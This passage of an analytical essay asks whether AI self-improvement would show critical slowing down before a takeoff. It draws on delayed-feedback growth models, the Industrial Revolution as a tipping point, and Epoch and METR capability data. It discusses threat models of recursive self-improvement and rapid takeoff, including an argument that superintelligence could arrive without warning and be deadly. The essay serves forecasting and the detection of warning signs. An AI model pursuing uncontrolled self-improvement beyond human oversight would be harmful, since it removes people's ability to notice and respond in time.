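All of these versions assume that an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, developers first have to build it into a new model. Training that model can take months, and Eth and Davidson count this delay among the main obstacles to a software explosion.

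## AI research as a delayed feedback loop

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay in a model of AI research. Of the published models, this one comes closest to predicting critical slowing down, because deviations from the expected path fade more slowly as the loop approaches its threshold.

### A frontier that hardens

In the model, capability x starts at 0 today and approaches a frontier at 1. Burtsev places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, as illustrations. With his reference values, the speed of progress is

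v = dx/dt = r·(1 − x)²·exp(Φ).

The baseline productivity r is 1/24 a year, chosen so that research without feedback would reach 0.5 in 2050, roughly when surveyed experts expect human-level AI. The factor (1 − x)² makes progress harder near the frontier, and Φ is the feedback that past improvements have added to research productivity.

An improvement adds to Φ only after a delay τ of half a year. The amount it adds depends on the realised gain, which is a fixed gain multiplied by the share of the improvement that survives evaluation, training and deployment to reach the next system. This share starts at one half and rises towards 1 as capability grows.

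Hardening, h, is the proportional loss of speed for each unit of progress. Here it equals 2/(1 − x), so it doubles between today and human-level AI. Burtsev's reproduction number is

R_AI = realised gain ÷ h.

If R_AI is above 1, the feedback from an improvement outweighs the added difficulty. R_AI therefore plays the same role as loop strength k. Doubling baseline productivity doubles the speed of progress but leaves R_AI unchanged.

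Burtsev compares four values of the gain. The times below are his, and the values of R_AI follow from his formula.

| Scenario | Gain | R_AI at the start | Highest R_AI | Years to x = 0.5 | Further years to x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercritical | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
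| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Without feedback, the two stages would take 24 and 72 years. Even in smooth scaling, where R_AI never comes near 1, feedback brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. The two fastest scenarios begin above the threshold, so an observer would not see R_AI approach it. Only the weak supercritical scenario crosses it from below.

### Recovery near the threshold

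Suppose a lucky breakthrough puts capability ahead of its path by a small amount y. Further progress becomes harder at once, but the extra capability doesn't help research until τ later. If r is constant, the lead changes at the rate

dy/dt = vh·[R_AI·y(t − τ) − y(t)].

If v, h and R_AI change slowly, a lead of the form exp(λt) satisfies this equation when λ = vh·[R_AI·exp(−λτ) − 1]. Near the threshold λ is small, so exp(−λτ) is close to 1 − λτ, and

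λ = vh(R_AI − 1)/(1 + vh·R_AI·τ).

Below the threshold, λ is negative, and the recovery rate m is −λ. As R_AI rises through 1, λ passes smoothly through zero, so the model shows critical slowing down. A longer delay makes recovery slower but doesn't move the threshold. Burtsev does not propose using variance or autocorrelation to detect the change.

### Fifty years against three

The weak supercritical scenario shows how hard the slowing would be to see. If Φ starts at zero, v is 1/24 a year and h is 2, so vh is about 0.083. With R_AI at 0.75, the recovery rate is about 0.02 a year and the correlation time is about 50 years. But when the model is solved forward from this start, R_AI reaches 1 after about 2.7 years, when x is about 0.11. Starting Φ at zero seems right, because the same calculation gives the 12.9 years to human-level AI that Burtsev reports.

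A deviation would fade by only a few per cent before the threshold. Over so short a time, shocks accumulate almost as they do in a random walk, and their variance grows with time whether R_AI is rising or staying at 0.75. An observer would also have data from only about five and a half cycles, each lasting half a year.

The crossing itself would be almost as hard to notice. R_AI peaks at 1.06 and falls back below 1 about five years after rising above it. Even at the peak, deviations grow by only about 0.5% a year. From the start until R_AI falls back below 1, the speed of progress stays between 0.039 and 0.042 a year. Burtsev points out that crossing the threshold need not coincide with an obvious takeoff, although the period of amplification leaves capability permanently higher than it would otherwise have been.

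### What the trend already shows

The fluctuations would add little even if someone could measure them precisely. Without a delay, and with outside conditions fixed, the speed of progress depends only on current capability. A breakthrough then moves research to a point it would have reached slightly later anyway, and from there it follows the same path. Its lead in time, δ, stays constant. Its lead in capability is

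y = vδ,

which shrinks exactly as fast as progress decelerates. If progress slows by 2% a year, deviations fade by 2% a year, and if progress speeds up, they grow.

The recovery rate therefore reaches zero when progress stops decelerating, and an observer could look for that moment directly in the trend. When the feedback is delayed, a disturbance that only shifts progress in time still produces a constant lead, and other disturbances come to resemble such a shift after a few delay periods. The yeast experiment was different because a population at its stable density has a flat trend, which doesn't show how strongly the population would recover from a disturbance. Its fluctuations can show this instead.

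The result also depends on how people measure capability. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength, so that measure has risen roughly exponentially.

Burtsev's threshold also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If we measured capability by how many times the remaining distance to his frontier had halved, R_AI in the weak supercritical scenario would start at 1.5 instead of 0.75, because hardening is half as strong relative to the realised gain on this scale. Deviations would grow from the start, even though the research was the same. At a true steady state, by contrast, the recovery rate is the same on any smooth scale.

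### Delay and the steady growth path

Burtsev's slowing seems to conflict with the growth equation, in which the recovery rate on the steady growth path stays at *an* however strong the loop is. The difference comes from outside inputs. If we measure progress by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, v becomes the growth rate g, hardening becomes b and R_AI becomes k. Without a delay, both models then give a recovery rate of

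vh(1 − R_AI).

When outside inputs grow steadily, v settles at an/(b(1 − k)), and its rise exactly cancels the fall in 1 − R_AI. Burtsev holds baseline productivity fixed in his reference scenarios, so v doesn't rise this way and the slowing remains.

The cancellation fails if improvements take time to reach the next system. A delay leaves steady growth at the same rate, but putting that rate into the formula for λ gives a recovery rate of about

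an(1 − k)/(1 − k + an·k·τ).

With no delay this equals *an*, but with any fixed delay it falls to zero at k = 1. Near the threshold, growth is so fast that rising difficulty soon cancels most of a lead. But by then the lead has already contributed to the next system, which restores a fraction k of it one delay later. The lead therefore shrinks only to about k times its previous size each cycle, much as a chain of infections shrinks from one generation to the next.

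With an = 0.4 a year and b = 1, as before, solving the delayed equation exactly gives these correlation times:

| k | Steady growth rate per year | No delay | Three-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.9 | 4 | 2.5 years | 4.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0.99 | 40 | 2.5 years | 27 years | 52 years |

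This is the best theoretical case for critical slowing down before takeoff, since it doesn't require outside inputs to be fixed or to add a constant amount. But the slowing down would be a poor warning in practice. With a six-month delay, the correlation time has risen by only a fifth when the steady growth rate has doubled, and has nearly tripled when growth is ten times as fast. The indicators also need k to drift slowly, so it would have to stay near 0.9 for much longer than seven years before fluctuations settled at their new size.

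Faster development cycles could also hide the slowing. Suppose k rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while AI systems help cut the delay from six months to three. The correlation time then rises only from 4.6 years to 4.8, although the steady growth rate doubles.

### Breakthroughs and networks of laboratories

The frontier may also move suddenly. Burtsev allows for a new architecture or training method that extends what researchers can achieve, immediately reducing hardening and raising R_AI. In the weak supercritical scenario, moving the frontier from 1 to 1.4 on the first day would raise R_AI from 0.75 to 1.05. No slowing would precede the change, because R_AI would skip the values just below 1.

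He expects that this can happen repeatedly. Each new research paradigm could start a period of self-amplification that ends as the paradigm's opportunities run out. On this view, a fall in R_AI below 1 wouldn't rule out takeoff.

Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none would alone. Burtsev represents a group of laboratories by a table of reproduction numbers, whose entries give the effect of each laboratory's improvements on its own later research and on that of its rivals. The group amplifies improvements if the table's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. For two identical laboratories, this eigenvalue is the sum of a laboratory's effect on itself and its effect on the other. If each has an internal reproduction number of 0.7 and gains 0.4 from the other, the eigenvalue is 1.1.

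An advance that both laboratories share would then grow, but a lead by one laboratory over the other would fade, with a reproduction number of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. An analyst who compared the laboratories to remove industry-wide trends would also remove the signal, and would find that deviations disappeared quickly.

Burtsev simulates three arrangements. In the open one, all three laboratories are below 1 on their own but share improvements freely. They go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, with 20% less research effort than in the reference case. Closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though the leading one starts exactly at 1. Under global competition, where the joint number is about 1.15, human-level AI arrives soonest, after 9.0 years, but going from there to superintelligence takes 4.4 years. These parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much one laboratory's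 improvements raise another's research productivity. The threshold for a whole industry could therefore be closer than it appears from any one company's internal data.

### Generation time and infinite growth

A delay also changes what happens above the threshold. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of the feedback loop its generation time, and shows that growth cannot become infinite by a finite date unless this time shrinks towards zero. If every cycle takes at least a month, for example, only a finite number can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability is still finite on that date.

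Capability can become infinite in finite time only if the lengths of all future cycles add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit over those cycles. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take two years in total. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total has no limit. Ord stresses that faster cycles matter more for this than larger gains. If the cycles shorten quickly enough, capability can grow by the same amount in each one.

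He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI systems work to double computer speed, and each doubling makes them work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. An infinite number of doublings would then finish within four years.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a version of the growth equation in which improvements take a fixed time to deploy. Any positive delay prevents infinite growth at a finite date, whatever the value of k. Growth above the threshold can still be extremely fast. With k at about 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system at 100 times its starting level would reach 10,000 times its starting level after about 6.4 months and 100 million times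 after about 13 months.

Ord thinks some minimum generation time is likely. Replacing the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, while improving the method of pretraining, the longest stage of building a model, takes months. An AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but he expects such a short loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same.

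He therefore thinks it plausible that progress would be exponential at human speed, then accelerate beyond that as AI shortened the cycles. Once the cycles could get no shorter, progress would again be exponential, but much faster, and would eventually level off. Most of the acceleration would happen while the delay was shrinking, which is when the fluctuations would be hardest to interpret.

### How few cycles an observer gets

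When R_AI is 0.9, near the threshold on the steady growth path, about 90% of a deviation remains after each cycle, so a hundred cycles would provide only about as much information as ten independent observations. Those hundred cycles would take 50 years at six months each, or 25 years at three months each. Either is far longer than R_AI is likely to stay constant.

Watching for acceleration takes fewer observations, but it can leave little time to respond. In the detection problem of Li and colleagues described earlier, which has no deployment delay, the time left depends on how large each improvement is. These results use the same growth exponent and error rate as before, with progress that initially corresponds to a doubling every 4.5 months:

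| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until detection | Average time left before infinite growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

Many small improvements give an earlier warning than a few large ones. The last row may be the most relevant for an observer who learns about progress only from major model releases, and in that row capability has grown 512-fold by the time of the warning. Li and colleagues present the dates as illustrations of their model, not forecasts.

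Their test relies on improvements arriving at shorter and shorter intervals. If every cycle takes the same time, acceleration can appear only in the size of the gains. Nine six-month cycles would take four and a half years.

Even a clear acceleration wouldn't show whether growth will become infinite by a finite date. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If the pattern continued, growth would keep speeding up but remain finite at every date. The outcome depends on all the later cycles, including how short they can become, so measurements over a limited period can provide evidence but not proof.

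Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and later reinforcement learning. Burtsev recommends measuring how much AI raises research productivity, how much of each gain reaches the next system, the length of a cycle, and the rate of hardening. Some of these quantities would be hard to estimate, but a company can measure the length of a cycle after completing one.

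## The Industrial Revolution and the case for a fold

The equations for AI research discussed so far contain growth thresholds but no fold. The Industrial Revolution is the subject of the best-developed theory of a takeoff in which a stable, slow state vanishes. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) tries to explain why income per person barely rose for thousands of years and then began to grow.

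### How the slow state vanishes

Parents in the model divide their time between work and raising children, and choose how many children to have and how much to educate them. Land is fixed, so a larger population means less income for each person. While people are near subsistence, higher income leads them to have more children. Better technology therefore eventually supports more people at the same income, as the economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798.

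Education is worthwhile only when technology is changing quickly, because in a static world children can learn what they need by watching their parents. Galor and Weil show that below a threshold rate of progress, parents choose not to educate their children. Progress in turn depends on education and on the size of the population, since more people produce more ideas.

A small population makes slow progress, so nobody educates their children. But the population keeps growing, and progress gradually speeds up until it reaches the threshold. Parents then start investing in education, which speeds up progress and makes education even more worthwhile.

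For a range of medium-sized populations, two states are stable: one without education, where progress is too slow to make education worthwhile, and one with an educated population, where progress is fast enough. An unstable state lies between them. An economy that starts in the slow state stays there, barring large shocks, until the population is big enough for that state to vanish.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Let progress be measured in multiples of the threshold, and let λ be the progress that an uneducated population makes, which rises with its size. If one generation has education e, suppose that progress is

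g = λ + 1.5e − 0.25e²,

and that the next generation's education is g − 1 if g is above 1, and zero otherwise.

| λ | Education in slow state | In unstable state | In fast state | Share of a small deviation left after one generation: slow state | Same: fast state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
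| 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 1.01 | none | none | 2.02 | none | 0.49 |

The fast and unstable states appear together at λ = 0.75. As λ rises to 1, the unstable state moves down until it meets the slow state, and both vanish. λ would have to fall below 1 to restore the slow state, and below 0.75 to force the economy back into it.

### A fold without slowing

In this model, a stable and an unstable state meet and vanish, as they do at a fold, but recovery doesn't slow beforehand. The two states meet at a corner, because education is exactly zero below the threshold. If a few parents in the slow state educate their children by chance, progress stays below the threshold and the next generation gets no education. The deviation disappears within one generation at both λ = 0.76 and λ = 0.99, although the largest shock the slow state can survive shrinks from 0.80 to 0.02.

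Income recovers too, and historians can observe that more easily. Galor and Weil's equations imply that in the slow state, each generation closes a fraction of any small gap in resources per worker equal to

land's share of output × (1 − c)/c,

where c is the share of their time that parents spend raising children. Faster progress lets the population grow faster, so c rises, but under their assumptions it stays below a fixed limit until the slow state vanishes. If land's share is 0.5 and c rises from 0.505 to 0.55, the fraction falls from 49% to 41%. That is some slowing, but the recovery rate doesn't approach zero.

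The sharp corner exists because every household in the model is the same. If some households valued education more than others, average education would rise smoothly with progress. The slow state would then vanish at an ordinary fold, and recovery would slow near it. The more alike the households were, the later the slowing would begin.

The change also needn't look abrupt. If λ stays at 1.01 in the example, education takes about eleven generations to get halfway to the fast state, or about 275 years at 25 years per generation. Galor and Weil describe a gradual change in Europe, where output grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.6% from 1700 to 1820. This is equally compatible with a fold and with smooth acceleration.

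### English wages after the Black Death

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates when English productivity began to grow and how quickly wages and population recovered from shocks. It uses ten-year averages from 1250 to the 1860s, mainly of unskilled building workers' real wages and population estimates.

Plagues, including the Black Death of 1348, halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose sharply. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had hardly changed. In the simplest version of their method,

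log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, assuming that the Black Death caused most of the change between them. They got 0.70, which means that a 10% smaller population raised wages by about 7%. They attributed any change in wages that population couldn't explain to productivity. Their full model adds capital, plagues and the response of population growth to income, and lets land become less important after the Industrial Revolution began.

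Bouscasse and colleagues found no productivity growth before 1600, then about 2% per decade until 1800 and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The starting date is uncertain: in the simple version of their model, there is a 60% probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680. An early start fits poorly with a theory that relies on education, because the large rise in English schooling that Galor and Weil cite came in the nineteenth century. However, Bouscasse and colleagues note that literacy had already risen in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, after the spread of printing.

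Population growth responded weakly to income. Doubling real income raised it by only an estimated 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. The population would take 354 years to recover half of a loss if people always worked the same number of days per year, or 116 years if working days varied as other research suggests. With constant working days, the estimated response is so uncertain that it could be zero.

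These half-lives correspond to correlation times of about 510 and 170 years. The 350 years of data before 1600 cover roughly 0.7 or 2 correlation times, far too few to reveal a trend in recovery. The estimates couldn't show one anyway, because Bouscasse and colleagues assume that the population response never changes and that α is fixed until 1770, which makes recovery constant before 1600.

After 1770, they do find slower recovery. Coal replaced energy from draught animals and firewood, both of which need a lot of land, so population growth depressed wages less. By 1860, the half-lives had lengthened to 556 and 241 years. This slowing came long after productivity began to grow, and it doesn't require a fold. In their model, productivity growth raises wages and population growth lowers them. As α falls, population growth lowers them less, so the steady wage rises. With productivity growth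 of 6% per decade, the steady wage is about 4 times its zero-growth level when α is at its pre-industrial value, and 19 times when α is at its 1860 value.

### Whether the response changed earlier

Other researchers have let the response of population to wages vary over time, with conflicting results. Nicolini (2007), in *Was Malthus right?*, found that population adjusted to wages as Malthus assumed only until the seventeenth century. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, used annual earnings instead of daily wages and found that the response weakened later. They estimate that a 10% rise in earnings raised the birth rate by about 9% before 1760 and 5% afterwards. The same rise lowered the death rate by about 4% before 1760 but had no statistically significant effect on it afterwards.

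By contrast, *Malthus and the Industrial Revolution* (Rathke and Sarferaz, 2014), using a method that lets every response change gradually from year to year, found that income affected deaths strongly after the 1750s. It also found that the effect of deaths on wages weakened over the whole period. Recovery depends on both links, so these results don't settle whether recovery slowed.

Rathke and Sarferaz also found that shocks to births, deaths and wages became smaller over the centuries. This would mislead anyone who used variance as a warning. If the shock size s and the recovery rate m both halved, the variance s²/(2m) would also halve, even though recovery had slowed.

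These three studies provide little evidence about the approach to 1600, since their data begin in 1541 or 1570. The English record therefore neither confirms nor rules out critical slowing down before growth began.

### What a fold in AI research would require

For AI research to have a fold, the same AI systems, staff and chips would have to support two stable levels of AI use, one low and one high. An unstable level would lie between them. Above it, use would rise to the high level, and below it, use would fall back to the low one. As AI systems improved, the low level would meet the unstable one and vanish, and use would jump to the high level. If the systems then became slightly worse, use would stay high.

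The cost of reorganising a laboratory could produce this pattern. In a laboratory designed for human researchers, an AI system that does one step of an experiment has to wait for people to do the steps before and after it. Managers have little reason to rebuild the laboratory when AI systems do only a tenth of the work. Once AI systems do enough of it, rebuilding around them is worth the cost, and each further task becomes easier to hand over.

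To put this in an equation, let u be the share of research work that AI systems do and q their quality on an arbitrary scale. Suppose that

du/dt = r·[S(q + 6u) − u], with S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

S gives the share that the laboratory would choose, between 0 and 1, and r is the speed at which it adjusts. The term 6u represents the advantage of having already reorganised. The recovery rate is

m = r·[1 − 6u(1 − u)].

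If adjustment takes three months (r = 4 a year), the correlation time is about 4 months when AI systems do 5% of the work, 13 months at 15% and more than six years at 20%. At 21% the low level disappears, and the AI systems' share of the work jumps to 96%. To undo the jump, AI systems would have to become worse than they were when they did 5% of the work.

This jump could also start self-sustaining acceleration. In the growth equation, the loop strength k is proportional to the share of research that AI systems do. If k is 1.5 at full automation, the jump would raise it from about 0.3 to 1.4.

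The slowing would appear in AI's share of the work, which outsiders can't easily observe. A laboratory could measure the slowing by timing how long the share takes to return to normal after an outage of its AI systems. But fluctuations would show a correlation time of six years only if q improved very slowly, and laboratories replace their models much more often than every six years.

The number 6 is a guess, and the result depends on it. At 4 or below, each q has only one level of use, so use rises smoothly. At 3, recovery slows to a quarter of its original rate as AI's share approaches one half, then speeds up again, so an observer would see a false alarm.

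The 2026 preprint *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* applies a similar equation to AI capability. In the model, outside forcing, such as added compute and investment, slowly raises capability until the low state vanishes. Capability then climbs quickly to a high state and stays there even if all the forcing stops. Without the term that limits growth at high capability, capability would become infinite in finite time.

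The preprint offers this as an analogy and doesn't derive the equation from how AI research works. The equation also assumes that capability falls back if the forcing stops before the threshold, but a laboratory that loses its funding keeps its algorithms. Because knowledge lasts, capability that stays high after conditions are reversed would be poor evidence of a fold. Whether AI use stayed high would be more informative.

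### Missing capabilities

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for thresholds on different grounds. Besides the feedback loop in the fission analogy, they suggest on the If Anyone Builds It website that AI systems may lack one or more abilities, such as long-term memory or continuous learning, that they need to make full use of the rest. If several abilities must each be good enough before the whole system works, the last improvement could have a much larger effect than earlier ones.

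*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems could automate all of AI research inside a laboratory "with no loud precursor events". Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people have to act before they know where the thresholds are. Their case that superintelligence would be deadly doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, but a fast takeoff would leave less time to prevent it.

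A small improvement in an AI system's reliability at each step could greatly increase its chance of finishing a whole research project. If a project has ten steps and the system completes each with 80% reliability, it finishes without an error 11% of the time. This rises to 60% at 95% reliability and 90% at 99% reliability.

The usual reply is that automation is partial for a long time, and the remaining human work holds research back. Suppose AI systems do a share s of the work almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. If every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, research speeds up by a factor of

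1/(1 − s).

Automating half the work of research doubles its speed, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. If AI systems acquire the missing abilities one by one, observers would see these increases well before full automation. A shortage of chips for experiments, or Trammell's limits on dividing up research, would spread the change over a longer period.

But under the same formula, most of the change could come at the end. Going from 90% to 99% automation makes research another ten times faster, unless something else limits it. And if half the work depends on a single missing ability, adding that ability could take research in one step from twice its original speed to the limit set by chips. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the remaining tasks need many separate abilities or the same few.

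Neither a missing ability nor feedback is enough to produce a fold, which also needs something that keeps AI use low until it reaches a tipping point, such as the cost of reorganising a laboratory. In the ten-step example, each level of reliability gives one success rate, and if reliability falls back, so does the success rate. No stable state disappears, so recovery has no reason to slow. Feedback alone can produce a growth threshold without a fold, as in the growth equation. AI could therefore cross either kind of threshold without critical slowing down, as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would suggest, although research might already have sped up noticeably.

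## The AI record from 2023 to 2026

Two public data series record AI capability in enough detail to be worth testing for critical slowing down. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, into a single score, because most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years. Between March 2023 and September 2026, 26 models set a record on the index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

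The other series is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It rose from about five minutes for GPT-4 to nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

### Signals that come from the measurements

The gaps between records are very uneven. In data from Epoch AI, no model beat GPT-4 for 352 days, while o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's record after seven days, or after 16 according to a later Epoch table that gives Gemini an earlier release date. The autocorrelation formula exp(−md) depends on both the gap d and the recovery rate m. With m at 0.4 a year, the correlation between successive records is 0.68 across a gap of 352 days and 0.98 across one of 16 days. As laboratories set records more often, successive values would become more strongly correlated even if recovery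 never slowed. Interpolating between records wouldn't fix this, because interpolation also adds correlation.

Measurement error has also changed. Epoch gives GPT-4's score an uncertainty range of 18 points and Gemini 3 Pro's a range of 7. If the errors shrank in that proportion, their variance fell about sevenfold, which could hide a real rise in the variance of progress.

The error ranges on METR's time horizon estimates widened. The range for GPT-5 runs from 67 to 271 minutes, a factor of four, while the range for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, a factor of eleven. On a logarithmic scale, the error variance tripled in under four months. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR said the top of the Opus 4.5 range was probably noise from limited test data. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours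 unreliable with its existing tasks. The variance can rise as models approach this ceiling, just as it would near a bifurcation.

*METR Time Horizons* describes how METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026. The estimated growth in horizons went from about 3.3-fold a year to tenfold for recent models, so indicators calculated before and after the revision aren't comparable. *General capability*, a forum post, points out that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of points on the index, as they do for IQ. Five points near the bottom of the scale may not represent the same improvement as five near the top, and a different spacing could change the trend in variance.

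### Why records look slow to recover

A series of records can only rise because it leaves out models that fall short of the record. This excludes most downward random variation and makes successive values look correlated even when the underlying results are not.

If laboratories made no progress and each new model's score were an independent draw from an exponential distribution, the margin by which each new record beat the last would be random and unrelated to earlier margins. The sequence of records would then be a random walk with upward steps, which has a recovery rate of zero. The indicators would therefore show recovery at its slowest, even though the data had no feedback and no approaching threshold.

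A model that scores above the trend by luck also holds the record until the trend catches up. A 3-point lead over the trend would last about four months if the trend rose by 8.3 points a year, but only about ten weeks at 15.5 points a year. Faster progress would therefore make these deviations look shorter-lived, regardless of any change in the recovery rate.

Using every model's score would avoid this problem, but some models score lower for reasons other than a shock to research. OpenAI released GPT-5 nano on the same day as GPT-5. GPT-5 nano scores about 140, 10 points below GPT-5, because OpenAI designed it to be cheap.

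### Twenty-six points in three and a half years

Even without these problems, 26 values would be too few. The standard error of an estimated autocorrelation is about 1/√n, or 0.2 for 26 values. An analyst looking for a rise would have to compare the first 13 values with the last 13, and the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of about 0.4. Only a rise of about 0.8 or more would stand out clearly from chance, but a tenfold fall in the recovery rate, from 1 to 0.1, raises the autocorrelation by only 0.53. Estimates from short records are also too low when the true autocorrelation is high, by about 0.3 on average for 13 values and a true autocorrelation of 0.90.

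Measuring capability more often, even daily, would help little. If recovery takes 2.5 years, as in the growth equation's example, the three-and-a-half-year record covers only 1.4 correlation times. The variance estimate would then be about as uncertain as if it came from one or two independent observations.

### The speed-up of 2024

The index's trend did change markedly. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to 17 records from December 2021 to late 2025, and the best fit had a break on 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 afterwards. The 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

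Epoch AI did not compare this fit with a smoothly accelerating curve. In another analysis, Epoch tested several curves on four measures of capability by checking how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and two separate straight lines generally predicted best. Epoch linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

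A steeper slope is not evidence of slower recovery, because a new training method can immediately make the path of research steeper without changing the recovery rate, as a stronger loop does in the growth equation.

Epoch AI finds that the record has risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This does not look like self-sustaining acceleration either, which would keep bending the line upwards.

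The break could produce the false signal that comes from fitting too rigid a trend, because a single straight line through the four years of records would be about 3.5 points too high near the break and too low at both ends.

Burtsev argues that the slope of a benchmark trend can't show whether research has crossed the threshold, because plentiful chips and staff can produce fast progress even when the feedback loop is weak.

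### Estimating loop strength directly

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate in September 2026. They calculate loop strength as the product of three numbers:

- **The return to research**, a/b in the growth equation, is 1 if efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, as they assume.
- **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5 index points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, or 4.5 points per doubling. This comes from the relation between the index and training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect.
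- **The response of research effort to capability** is the percentage by which one more index point raises research effort. They found almost no direct evidence for this number.

The missing number is how much one more index point raises research productivity. They calculated that it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to be greater than 1.

To compare this with experience, they used two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from around that time showed no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a loop strength k of just under 0.6.

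Reasonable changes to the inputs can move the answer a long way:

| Assumption changed | Gain per point needed | Estimated gain per point | Loop strength k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| AI doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Research effort grew ninefold a year, not threefold | 31% | 9% | 0.28 |
| Efficiency grew tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |

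Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of tenfold growth in efficiency, which would already put the loop above the threshold. They also think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research effort may have grown faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

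They think the loop is getting stronger because recent models have helped with research much more than early ones did. In one comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Research productivity is hard to infer from code output, however. METR (2026) explained in July that the eightfold rise could mean that AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast while other tasks held researchers back, or that coding had sped up much less but the extra code was more valuable.

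### A doubling inside Anthropic

Anthropic also publishes the share of its AI research that its Claude models lead under human supervision. This share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share doesn't measure how much faster research became, or loop strength, which depends on how much the next improvement would add.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the staff survey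 in Anthropic's previous risk report for its sample size, framing and imprecise questions.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reached a different conclusion. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3, and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain how long it had lasted.

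If METR is right, takeoff has begun at Anthropic, in the sense that progress is speeding up because AI does more of the research. Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the data from public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added unreleased models, which an indicator calculated from public records would have left out.

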